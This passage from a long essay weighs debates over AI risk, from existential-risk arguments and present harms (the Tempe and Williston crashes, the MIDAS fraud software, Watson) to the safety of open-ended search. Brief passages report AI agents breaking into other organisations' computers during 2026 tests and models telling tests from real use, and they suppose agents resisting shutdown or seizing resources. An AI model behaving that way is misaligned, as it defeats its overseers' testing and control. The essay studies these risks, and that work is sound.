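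Researchers might also get very little warning. Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, in which the chain reaction depended on how many further reactions each reaction set off. If each improvement to an AI leads on average to 0.9994 more, a single improvement produces a chain of about 1,700 before the process stops, but at 1.0006 the expected chain never ends. The two numbers are almost the same, so researchers who see slow progress might not notice that they are close to the threshold. Yudkowsky also concluded that researchers had to start training years before anyone urgently needed them, citing the rule of thumb that nobody does outstanding work in a field without ten years of effort.

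The claim that there may be no second attempt seems to me the weakest of the four. It holds only if abilities jump suddenly or a system hides its faults until it is too powerful to stop. If abilities grow gradually and systems fail in small ways first, people will get second attempts, and learning from deployed systems becomes much more useful.

### Three claims about present and future safety

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, are unusually clear about how far work on today's systems helps with dangerous future ones. They use "existential safety" to mean preventing human extinction, and they don't think AI would need to be superintelligent, or even as intelligent as a person, to pose that risk. They make three claims about how existential safety relates to the safety of present systems.

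The first is that AI systems in use at the time were too limited in their abilities and range of applications to pose an existential risk.

Their second claim is that solving the safety problems of present systems could help with existential safety, but only if the solutions generalise to more powerful systems. For example, a method that prevents self-driving cars from killing pedestrians might also work in a far more capable machine. If it stops working as systems become more powerful, people may still rely on it because its earlier success gave them "a false sense of security".

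The hospital case shows how this could happen. Researchers reduced the disparity by changing the label, which they could do because the hospital also had records of patients' illnesses. If a future system designs a power grid too complicated for any engineer to check, a better label would still help, but there may not be one. A team that has succeeded at relabelling for ten years might be slow to notice this.

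Their final claim concerns problems that many people don't classify as safety, such as fairness, accountability and transparency. An unfair loan decision doesn't threaten human survival, but if AI systems gain much more influence over the world, survival could depend on who governs them and whether they do so fairly, much as a badly governed state can endanger the public today.

This position is more moderate than either camp's slogans. It gives people who care only about extinction a reason to study present accidents and a reason to distrust some of the resulting fixes. Critch and Krueger add that most work relevant to existential safety is also relevant to smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it in terms of those problems, which are more concrete. Some papers that open with a present-day accident may therefore have been motivated by a larger worry.

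The claim that deployed systems pose no existential risk described systems in 2020, and both reasons for it have weakened. The range of applications is no longer narrow, because people now use chatbots for almost any written task. The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, concluded that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant abilities, such as working autonomously. It also found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before. This makes the warning about false security more pressing, since a safety method may now appear to work only because the model behaves differently during the test.

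In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. A break-in of that kind is nowhere near a threat to human survival. But by 2026 someone had to check that a new model was too limited to be an existential risk, which people could assume in 2020.

### Harms that add up

The catastrophe described so far is a single event with a single cause. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the "decisive" hypothesis and also describes an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The accumulative hypothesis doesn't require any individual system to be superintelligent or to have a goal.

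Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Any one of these problems might have been manageable in a healthier society.

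If this is right, the division between present harms and existential risk partly disappears. Kasirzadeh includes discrimination in her list of social risks and cites the study of the hospital software as an example. She argues that researchers should study how some of these harms, though not necessarily all, might contribute to a collapse, and give this as much attention as the failure of a superintelligence.

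A rising number of incidents would not be enough to show that harms are accumulating in this sense, because societies also repair damage. Suppose that each year AI does 2 units of damage to public trust, and courts, journalists and schools repair 20% of the existing damage. The damage will level off at $2/0.2 = 10$ units. For it to keep growing towards a collapse, the damage has to weaken the repair. For example, false news stories might bankrupt the newspapers that would have corrected them. Kasirzadeh assumes that society's capacity for self-correction shrinks as harms build up, but someone needs to measure whether it does.

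Researchers would also have to show that the harms interact, so that surveillance and job losses do more damage together than the sum of what each does alone, and they would need to know roughly where the threshold lies. Kasirzadeh leaves setting thresholds to later work and says that a major challenge is to build models of these feedbacks and validate them against historical data and controlled experiments. The early warning signs of a collapse are also an open question. Until someone does this work, her paper describes a possible mechanism without evidence that it is operating.

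She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks travel quickly, but the world recovered from it, so it is at best weak evidence for an irreversible collapse. It is also hard to tell how much of the final collapse in the 2040 story is due to the smaller harms that came before, because the story includes engineered pathogens and a cyberattack on three continents, which would be disasters in any society.

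### Speculation without a record

The obvious objection is that nobody has seen these harms happen. The astronomer Martin Rees, who took other threats to humanity seriously, placed early believers in runaway machine intelligence at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared their belief to the Christian doctrine of the Rapture. Burden and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the field, call his scepticism perfectly reasonable, because those early ideas had neither a formal framework nor observations to support them. They describe the work of the 2000s as more rigorous because it used decision theory to model AI systems as rational agents. Such modelling can show what follows from its assumptions, but not that real systems will satisfy them.

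A lack of data on AI catastrophe doesn't entitle anyone to treat the risk as negligible. Yudkowsky went further, accepting that there were no statistics from which to calculate the chance of such a catastrophe and replying that this makes it "more worrisome, not less". That is too strong, because without data the true risk may be lower than we think as well as higher. Expert opinion is a poor substitute for data, but in a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers that Critch and Krueger cite, the median respondent gave a 5% probability that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

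A better reply is that we can sometimes predict where a process will end without having seen it before. Yudkowsky's example is a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict where they will arrive because he knows where the driver is trying to go. Similarly, under the argument from instrumental goals, we are supposed to be able to infer something about a machine's behaviour from the fact that it is pursuing a goal at all. This kind of reasoning is legitimate, but it works for the driver partly because we have a lot of experience with drivers.

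It is also reasonable to ask for a record of smaller events, but not of human extinction, because no one would survive to record it. If the argument is right, sufficiently capable agents should sometimes resist shutdown or take resources they weren't given when doing so helps with a task, and researchers can look for both behaviors in systems that aren't yet dangerous.

Other critics grant that the problem is important but think it is too early to work on it usefully. Yudkowsky took this objection more seriously than the charge of speculation. He agreed that a sudden hundred million dollars in grants would probably attract people with no real interest in the problem and produce "anti-science", and in 2006 he wanted only modest funding for researchers who had come to it on their own. But he denied that being unready makes the danger any smaller. He was right about that, but it doesn't settle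 how much money and attention the problem should get while other people need help with harms AI has already caused them.

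## The view that people already harmed should come first

Brian Russell, a father of two in Michigan, had to file for bankruptcy after the state's MIDAS software falsely flagged him for unemployment fraud. His was one of more than 20,000 such cases, according to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). The state took two years to clear him. An official might have spared him this by checking the accusation before acting on it.

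Critics who start from cases like Russell's can accept that advanced AI could be dangerous. They object that safety researchers cite real harm to explain why the field matters, but then study only the model and leave out the agency that bought the software, the worker assigned to watch it and the regulator who never asked for a test. If those people and organisations cause much of the harm, research on models will leave much of it in place, however capable AI becomes.

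In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared four real cases with three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues set out in 2016. They chose cases that seemed to fit each problem, then asked what the problem's description left out. Because they chose the cases to fit, their short workshop paper can show that the 2016 vocabulary has gaps, but not how often those gaps matter.

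### The test drive in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with experimental driving software and employed an operator to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency.

Raji and Dobbe treat the crash as a failure of safe exploration, because Uber was developing its software by running an unfinished version on public roads. The term fits only loosely, since the danger in the 2016 paper comes from a machine that tries unfamiliar actions in order to learn from them. Uber's car was following its usual rules while the company learned from how it performed.

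The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and found that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it never identified that she was crossing. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

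The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Its rules delayed braking for a second in case of a false alarm, and ruled out emergency braking if that could only make the crash less severe. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the car hit the woman. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

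Uber expected its unfinished software to make mistakes, so it put a person in the car. But it had also stopped sending a second operator, switched off Volvo's emergency braking because of possible radar interference, and rarely reviewed footage from the cameras pointed at its operators. Someone working on safe exploration would ask how the software should behave when it is unsure what it has seen, but would have no particular reason to ask why managers weren't watching the footage. Raji and Dobbe want safety research to cover that kind of question too.

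Raji and Dobbe overstate the investigators' findings, though. They write that the NTSB declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause, but the NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their inattention as contributing factors, and traced all three to the company's safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

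This correction doesn't undermine the critics' wider argument. The NTSB cited a large body of research showing that people are very bad at monitoring automation, and found that Uber hadn't adequately recognised the risk. But the investigation also gives some support to people who would rather work on the software. When Uber ran a simulation with a September 2018 version of its software, the car identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber was testing its own product, so the result deserves some caution, but it suggests that better software could have saved her, just as closer supervision might have.

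### The Autopilot crash near Williston

On 7 May 2016, a truck was turning left across the path of a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, when the car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath it, killing the Tesla's driver. He was using Autopilot, which controlled the car's speed and kept it in its lane.

Raji and Dobbe put this case under safe exploration too, since Tesla uses data from its customers' cars to train new versions of its software. They also connect it with research on "safe interruptibility", or making sure that people can stop a machine. The driver could have taken over from Autopilot at any time, but this didn't help him because he wasn't paying attention.

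The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports that during 37 minutes of automated driving on that trip, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Tesla had advised drivers to use the system only on limited-access roads, such as motorways, but the software let them use it elsewhere. The system used force on the steering wheel to measure whether a driver was engaged, which the investigators considered a poor substitute for knowing where the driver was looking. This is much like the mistake in the hospital software, where the makers used cost to stand for need, except that in the car the poor measure was in the safety feature itself.

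Raji and Dobbe's account of the cause is again incomplete. They mention the car driver's overreliance on automation but omit the truck driver's failure to yield the right of way, which the NTSB lists first in its statement of probable cause. The NTSB also attributes the crash to the car driver's inattention, and it lists Autopilot's design, which permitted him to disengage from driving for long periods, as a contributing factor.

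Raji and Dobbe also describe a "bewildered and terrified driver" who wasn't prepared to act, but the investigators found no indication that he was aware of the impending crash. Unawareness is a bigger problem for research on interruptibility than panic, because a simpler control might help a frightened driver, while a driver who doesn't notice the danger won't use any control.

Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise crossing traffic, and the federal road safety regulator found no defect in the car's crash-avoidance systems. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers stop drivers from using such systems in conditions they weren't designed for. Then another Tesla driver died in a very similar crash with a truck at Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB again blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on Autopilot. This time it added that Tesla had contributed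 by not limiting the system to suitable conditions, and the regulator by having no method of checking manufacturers' safeguards. The Delray Beach crash is better evidence for the critics than anything in Raji and Dobbe's paper, because the NTSB already knew about the weakness and had proposed a remedy that required no new science.

### Netflix's data and a cancer adviser

Netflix published its subscribers' film ratings, with the names removed, for the Netflix Prize, a contest for outsiders to build a better recommendation system. Researchers showed how to identify some of the subscribers. A class action, *Doe v. Netflix*, followed, and Netflix cancelled a further contest.

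Raji and Dobbe classify this as a negative side effect, like the vase that the box-moving robot knocked over. But the robot caused harm by acting, whereas Netflix put its subscribers at risk by publishing the data, before any new system was recommending films, so a penalty on the system's effects on its surroundings would not have helped. Raji and Dobbe add that the side-effects framing assumes a well-meaning designer who has overlooked something, although companies sometimes knowingly put other people at risk because they expect to benefit. They also doubt that Netflix would have backed down without the unusually strong US legal protection for viewing records.

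People who hold this view also point to harms that come from building AI, regardless of how the finished model behaves. Examples include low-paid workers labelling disturbing images, companies collecting millions of photos of people's faces, and the energy that training uses.

Amodei and his co-authors had explicitly left privacy to others, so it is a little unfair to fault their category over the Netflix case. The critics could reply that they object to this exclusion. Researchers can define "accident" however they like, but the definition does not help a subscriber whose viewing history becomes public.

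The last case is a system that used IBM's Watson to advise on cancer treatment. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million in it over five years. Raji and Dobbe match it to the problem of scalable oversight. They say privacy laws prevented access to patient records, so Watson's recommendations came from medical guidelines and journal articles instead.

Raji and Dobbe give an example from IBM's Watson. In 2018, a new drug won approval on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. The results were so striking that doctors revised the guidelines for treating lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe think the developers should first have asked whether machine learning suited the job, whereas scalable oversight assumes that someone has already decided to use it and needs a way to supervise it with less effort.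 They contrast this case with IBM's work on genetic data, which they call the most successful use of Watson. Genetic data is structured and consistently recorded.

This is the weakest of the four cases. Raji and Dobbe say that the programme ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on real patients, so the hospital lost money but nobody was injured. The drug example can't explain why the project failed, because the article they cite on its closure dates from 2017. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji and colleagues give a different account, in which IBM did work with M. D. Anderson's leukaemia records but couldn't reliably extract details such as when patients had received which therapy. That would make the problem messy data rather than missing data.

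### Products that do not work

Raji and Dobbe conclude from their cases that technical malfunction is hardly ever blamed in official accounts. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Raji and colleagues that many deployed AI products don't work.

Some people who hold this view argue that critics of AI often assume, as its sellers do, that it works. Someone who wants to make hiring software fair usually takes for granted that it can pick good employees, and someone who fears a machine with the wrong goal takes for granted that engineers can build one that pursues goals effectively.

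To show how products fail, one study reviewed a public repository of more than 800 AI controversies and selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. It sorted the failures into four types.

- **Impossible tasks.** Some software claims to infer criminality from a person's face, which has no plausible connection with it.
- **Engineering failures.** Idaho used an algorithm to set limits on assistance for people with disabilities. Its developers had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of errors. Staff who reviewed appeals said they had no authority to question the result.
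- **Failures after deployment.** A language model in Google's search engine answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things *not* to do.
- **Communication failures.** The American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's facial recognition software on its default setting, and it falsely matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a much stricter setting, but it had promoted the product with the looser one.

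In practice, this argument makes some decisions easier. A regulator has to weigh a working product's benefits against its harms, and people will disagree about the balance, but there is little to weigh if the product doesn't work. Existing law can also help. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive anyone. People like Russell then don't have to wait for researchers to agree on what makes an algorithm fair, or for a solution to AI alignment.

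The 283 cases can't show how much of the harm from AI comes from products that don't work, because Raji and colleagues selected cases where the technology had failed. "Working" is also hard to define, and they concede that they don't define it precisely. They cite the hospital software as a product that doesn't work, but it was good at predicting cost, which is what its makers had built it to do.

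That example also weakens their argument about more powerful AI. They call the fear of losing control of a highly intelligent machine "extremely premature", arguing that a system has to work before it can work too well. But a system with a misspecified goal can fail at what people wanted it to do and still be very good at something else.

Some systems are dangerous because they work most of the time. The NTSB observed that the better an automated system is, the more likely its operator is to become complacent and miss a failure. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. The operator probably couldn't have watched television if they'd had to take over from the software every few minutes.

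In 2022, Raji and colleagues wrote that it was "not controversial" to regard loss of control as remote. That claim has been harder to defend since 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents carried out break-ins that required competence.

Writers on AI safety have adopted part of the functionality argument. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) includes a taxonomy of functionality issues and treats misunderstandings about what a product can do as a source of risk. It also mentions research suggesting that more capable models make fewer mistakes with negation, the kind of mistake behind the seizure answer. Some failures of this kind may therefore disappear as models improve, but more capable models would also make the fear of losing control less premature.

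### Who decides what counts as safety

In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks and harms matter. This argument applies even if everyone agrees that AI might kill millions of people, because they would still have to decide how much harm to tolerate in the meantime and who should bear it.

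In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) say that a small community now makes many of these decisions. They rely partly on 2023 work by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who studied AI safety as a community, much of it developed outside universities, with its own vocabulary, shared methods and overlapping sources of funding. Ahmed and colleagues pointed out that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it.

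Silva and Oduro's most concrete evidence comes from AI companies' safety frameworks. These set thresholds at which a company must add safeguards, and they mostly deal with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. Under NVIDIA's framework, an ethics committee reviews "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. They argue that the frameworks determine which tests people build, and that those tests shape which research can be funded and published.

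They also counted conference papers and found that safety papers seldom mention direct harm to society. This is partly because of how they had a language model sort the papers. They defined ethics research as work on harms such as discrimination, and safety research as work on highly capable systems, and put each paper in only one group, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would normally count as ethics.

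Defenders of the field could say this is just a division of labour. Cancer researchers aren't neglecting heart disease if other people are working on it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, find that the two fields already share several concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They also warn that if the fields divide the work cleanly, both can miss problems that belong to both.

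The reply is more convincing for research than for the frameworks. Under a typical framework, a company has to act if its model becomes too useful to hackers, but not if it consistently disadvantages Black patients. A company might fairly answer that frameworks should concentrate on dangerous capabilities because few laws deal with them, while discrimination is already illegal in many settings. However, legal remedies usually come only after someone has been hurt and can prove it, whereas a threshold is supposed to apply before release. Companies could add a threshold for discrimination without first settling how likely human extinction is.

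Some prominent people talk as if the threat of extinction settled which harms should come first. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that once we are all extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". This is true, but what to work on depends on how likely extinction is and how much the work would reduce the risk. People can also guard against a disaster while dealing with smaller problems, as they do when they buy smoke alarms and still mend a leaking roof.

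### The dispute over intellectual ancestry

A separate criticism is about where concern with AI catastrophe came from. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres connect many influential people and organisations in AI safety with overlapping movements that include transhumanism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements' ideas about intelligence and human improvement to early twentieth-century eugenics.

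Silva and Oduro combine this history with the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he stood for all of humanity. On their reading, AI safety leaves out racism because the field's founders inherited an idea of humanity that had excluded Black people from the start. The field therefore classes harm to Black people as bias and reserves the word "catastrophe" for harm to "humanity".

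The argument about priorities and this history should be judged separately, since either could be right even if the other is wrong. An idea with a bad history can also be correct or useful. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about every link, that would not show that a capable machine will accept being switched off. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to detect discrimination.

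The history might help explain why a community overlooks some harms, but there are simpler explanations, such as that people who wanted to study discrimination already had their own conferences. It also fits some safety researchers much better than others. Someone can work on stopping a car from hitting pedestrians without having any view about the far future. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it an oversimplification to treat all safety researchers as committed longtermists, or to treat ethics researchers as people who deny what AI can do.

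### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

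The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, which assumes that people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones to begin with. That supports Lazar and Nelson, because it suggests that the public would not choose the same priorities as the people who write safety frameworks.

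Participants in the experiments read only a few headlines, so the results can't rule out a slower effect from years of news coverage. The experiments also measured attitudes, while the critics are at least as concerned about money and effort. Someone can worry more about extinction without worrying less about biased hiring software, but a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both, and a legislator's staff have limited time for AI. The small group of people who make these decisions may also react differently from the general public.

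Finding out whether safety work displaces work on present harms would require tracing budgets. The charge would be much stronger if funders had cut their support for research on discrimination when they began funding work on catastrophic risk, or if researchers had left the first field for the second to find jobs. If the money came from donors who would otherwise have spent it on something unrelated to AI, work on present harms would have lost no funding, even if its share of the total had fallen.

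## The view that open-ended AI needs its own safety work before deployment

The hospital software, the flattering chatbot and the imaginary paperclip machine all had a stated objective. People who disagree about whether present or future harms matter more still mostly discuss systems like these, in which someone chose what to optimise. A fourth group worries about AI that people build without a specific goal, in the hope that it will come up with things they wouldn't have known to ask for.

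Ecoffet and colleagues argued in 2020 that open-ended search needs its own safety agenda. They started from the harms of AI already in use, but pointed out that most of the safety research prompted by those harms assumed a machine tied to a particular objective, so it concentrated on getting the objective right. In open-ended search, the rule that drives the system is only loosely connected to what the designer hopes to get from it.

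Everyday uses of AI, such as loan decisions and parole recommendations, don't involve open-ended search. Real accidents help explain why AI safety research exists, but the case for extending it to open-ended AI has to rest on how open-ended systems work.

Ecoffet and his co-authors thought people would want to build open-ended AI because AI researchers were already automating parts of their own work, such as designing neural networks. Taken far enough, this automation would lead to a program that runs its own AI research. The program would have to explore ideas without knowing which would succeed, much as AI researchers spent many years unsure whether deep neural networks would be useful.

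### Three levels of goals

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels. The ideal objective is what the designer wants, which includes not hurting anyone. The explicit incentives are the rules that drive the search, such as those that determine which candidates reproduce. If the search produces agents that can learn, the agent incentives are whatever those agents have come to pursue.

Suppose a company wants household robots that help people. It sets up a simulated world in which robots that find enough electricity get copied, with small changes, and the rest disappear. The company hopes competition will make the robots clever, and that this will make them useful. The chargers in the simulation happen to be brightly lit, so the robots evolve to seek out bright light.

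The company wants helpful robots, but the explicit incentive it gives them is to find electricity, and a robot might do that very well by draining other robots' batteries. In the 2020 scheme, this gap is a specification problem. The gap between finding electricity and seeking light is a robustness problem, because the agent's incentive made sense only in the conditions in which it evolved. It does no harm until someone puts a robot in a real house, where it spends the day under a lamp. There is also an assurance problem, because nobody wrote the attraction to light into the robot, so its owner may have no idea why it won't leave the lamp.

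In directed search, the designer usually rewards the program directly for meeting the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants a program to classify photographs accurately rewards it for accuracy. The designer of an open-ended search has to guess which conditions will lead to useful inventions, and Ecoffet and his co-authors think this may make safety harder.

The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the hospital software's objective also did not match what its users wanted. But a better label was available for that software. The robot company may have no better rule to switch to, because nobody knows which way of copying robots leads to helpful ones.

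### Evolution as a case study

Ecoffet and colleagues work through the three levels by treating biological evolution as if someone had started it to produce beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection to intelligence, yet it led to human beings.

People's incentives later diverged from evolution's explicit incentive to reproduce. Hunger used to make people eat enough to survive, but in rich countries, according to the 2020 paper, obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does. Sexual desire reliably led to children until people invented birth control. Someone who wanted evolution to maximise reproduction would call these alignment failures.

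Ecoffet and his co-authors think that some of humans' divergence from evolution's incentives is the best thing about us. The ability to reason presumably spread because it helped our ancestors survive, but people now use it to question their own desires and to pursue love, justice and art. A society that cared only about reproduction would drop most of these as inefficient. So it might be desirable for agents from an open-ended search to depart from the incentives that produced them, unlike a paperclip-making AI that could fully understand that its goal is trivial and still pursue it.

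They don't claim that artificial agents would turn out well. They accept that the orthogonality thesis, which allows a highly intelligent agent to have a worthless goal, has fairly strong philosophical support. They want researchers to find out how human morality evolved and whether it was likely to evolve. They also think it matters whether there are objective moral facts, as moral realism holds, because agents might then be more likely to reason their way to our moral views. But as Bostrom pointed out, a very capable machine might be unable to grasp such facts.

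The evolution case has an unaddressed problem. We approve of humans pursuing goals other than reproduction, but we are the ones who changed goals. The designers of an open-ended AI would be in evolution's position, except that they have something to lose. An AI that reasoned its way to abandoning its original incentives might be as pleased with the result as we are with ours, even if the result left no room for people.

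Whether humans count as a success of evolution also depends heavily on the ideal objective we choose. If we imagine that evolution's purpose was to produce beneficial intelligence, humans are a success almost by definition. But the same incentive to survive and reproduce also produced tapeworms. Evolution shows that agents can depart from the process that made them and do worthwhile things, but a designer can't learn from it how to get that kind of departure instead of a worse one.

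### Foxes, bees and toads

Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended system to the regulator of an economy, who can change the incentives but doesn't decide what companies will invent. They also imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, so discoveries come quickly but may include better biological or nuclear weapons. In the other, a central agency controls what scientists work on and what they tell each other, which is safer but slow. Nobody knows exactly how to get most of the benefits of the free society with little of the risk.

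Controlling open-ended AI might be impossible in practice if small early changes have large and unpredictable effects much later. But it might be easier than it looks if very different histories tend to lead to similar results, as when unrelated species evolve similar adaptations. Ecoffet and his co-authors found the evidence mixed.

Some precedents are encouraging. People bred wolves into friendly and useful dogs, and breeders produced tame foxes within about 30 generations. Some attempts to intervene in whole ecosystems have gone badly. "Killer bees" resulted from an attempt to increase honey production. Cane toads did great damage to wildlife in Australia and did not solve the problem they were released to solve.

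These examples don't really conflict, because they involve different kinds of control. A fox breeder chooses which animals in every generation will have offspring, while someone who releases toads gives up that power on the first day. These cases suggest that people can reshape what an open-ended process has produced if they keep control of reproduction, but that they are much worse at predicting what happens when they release something into a complicated environment. For AI, this supports keeping the search in a closed simulation and inspecting what it produces. This approach is less helpful if the product keeps evolving after release.

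### The experiments proposed in 2020

The 2020 paper recommends studying controllability in small systems, where a failure does no damage. One proposed experiment is based on a question from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who asked what would happen if we could replay the history of life, and doubted that human-level intelligence would evolve again. Researchers would save the state of an open-ended search partway through, then continue from that state many times with different random numbers. If the runs produce similar results, designers might be able to predict how the system will behave. If the results vary widely, a safe outcome in one run is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

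Researchers have since carried out experiments of this type, though not with safety in mind. In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) evolved 1,000 populations of small computer programs that had to classify a number as small, large or neither. Only three populations produced a perfect program. For each of these, they restarted evolution 100 times from each generation before the success to estimate how likely success was from that point.

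In one population, the estimated chance of producing a perfect program jumped from 1% to 40% in a single generation, while the best program's score stayed at 75%. A perfect program appeared 36 generations later. Anyone watching only the scores would have missed the jump. If the outcome had been a dangerous ability, the system could have become far more likely to develop it long before there was anything for testers to detect.

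The forking method would work poorly as an early warning. Ferguson and Lalejini point out that working out a population's prospects by replaying it takes longer than letting the original run finish. The method also works best for an outcome that has already happened at least once, whereas designers want a warning before the first catastrophe. Their programs also had a fixed goal, so the experiment didn't test the method on open-ended search.

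Flow-Lenia, a simulation in which patterns of matter move and interact according to simple rules, is closer to the kind of system the 2020 paper was about. In *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026) continued copies of the simulation from identical states, with different random events in each. The copies soon differed from each other about as much as simulations with different rules did. This is discouraging because the rules are the designer's main way of influencing the system, but two runs can differ a great deal in detail without differing in anything that affects safety.

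Akhtyrchenko and colleagues also found that the simulation's possible futures diverged more when they started from states in which its parts were behaving in more varied ways. If other open-ended systems behave similarly, designers could at least learn to recognise when a system is becoming hard to predict.

Recent systems built on language models look quite different. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model rewrote a program 300 times in a row, with 30 independent runs for each of four prompts. Runs with the same prompt behaved very similarly. A run went through an average of 140 different program structures with one prompt but 1.7 with another, so most runs with the second prompt kept producing variants of a single template.

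*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found much the same in 15 long simulations of language models interacting with each other. The models' output quickly narrowed and stayed close to where it had started, and separate runs didn't differ much. Discussions between people on Reddit, matched for topic and length, were more varied.

These runs started independently instead of branching from a shared past, so they don't exactly match the 2020 proposal, but they are relevant to the same question. They suggest that some systems that look open-ended are fairly predictable, and that designers have real control through their choice of prompt. But the systems are predictable largely because they stop producing new ideas. If someone finds a way to prevent that, these results may no longer be reassuring.

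Another proposal, selective discovery, would test whether a search can find good products without ever trying bad ones. It would use an algorithm that divides possible products into categories and keeps the best example found in each. For example, a program that evolves pictures might have a category for each kind of object. The researcher would list the objects it should learn to draw well and those, such as weapons, that it must never draw convincingly. The program would have to detect that it was getting close to a convincing picture of a gun without producing one. It might do so by avoiding related categories, but this could also exclude useful pictures, and the experiment would measure how many.

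The two-simulation test models the move from a simulation to the real world. Testing physical robots is slow and expensive, especially if the search also generates new obstacle courses for them. Researchers would instead evolve agents in a crude simulation, then move them to a more accurate one that stands in for reality. A simple version would change only some physical constants, such as the strength of gravity. This would be easy to repeat many times, but the researchers would choose how the two simulations differ, which they can't do for a simulation and the real world.

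Both problems were still on the research agenda in 2026. Sheth and colleagues' research directions include keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, and they call work on accurate simulations promising. Researchers have made more progress on another idea from 2020, guiding open-ended search with a model of human preferences. They now use language models to predict what people will find interesting and steer the search towards it. This addresses usefulness more than safety, because a dangerous discovery, such as a new poison, can also be interesting.

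### Open-endedness as a route to superhuman AI

In 2020, open-ended search could seem like a specialist interest. In 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that superhuman AI requires it.

They start from the premise that a superhuman system would have to be better than people at a wide range of tasks, including making discoveries. A model trained on a fixed collection of human writing can learn what is in it, but a sufficiently capable observer who knew the collection equally well would eventually stop being surprised by its output. To go further, a system has to form hypotheses, test them, and use the results to decide what to try next, as scientists do. They doubt that anyone could collect a suitable dataset in advance, because people seldom record the whole process of developing an idea. Language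 models would still be useful, because they have learned something about what people find interesting and can steer the search away from useless novelties.

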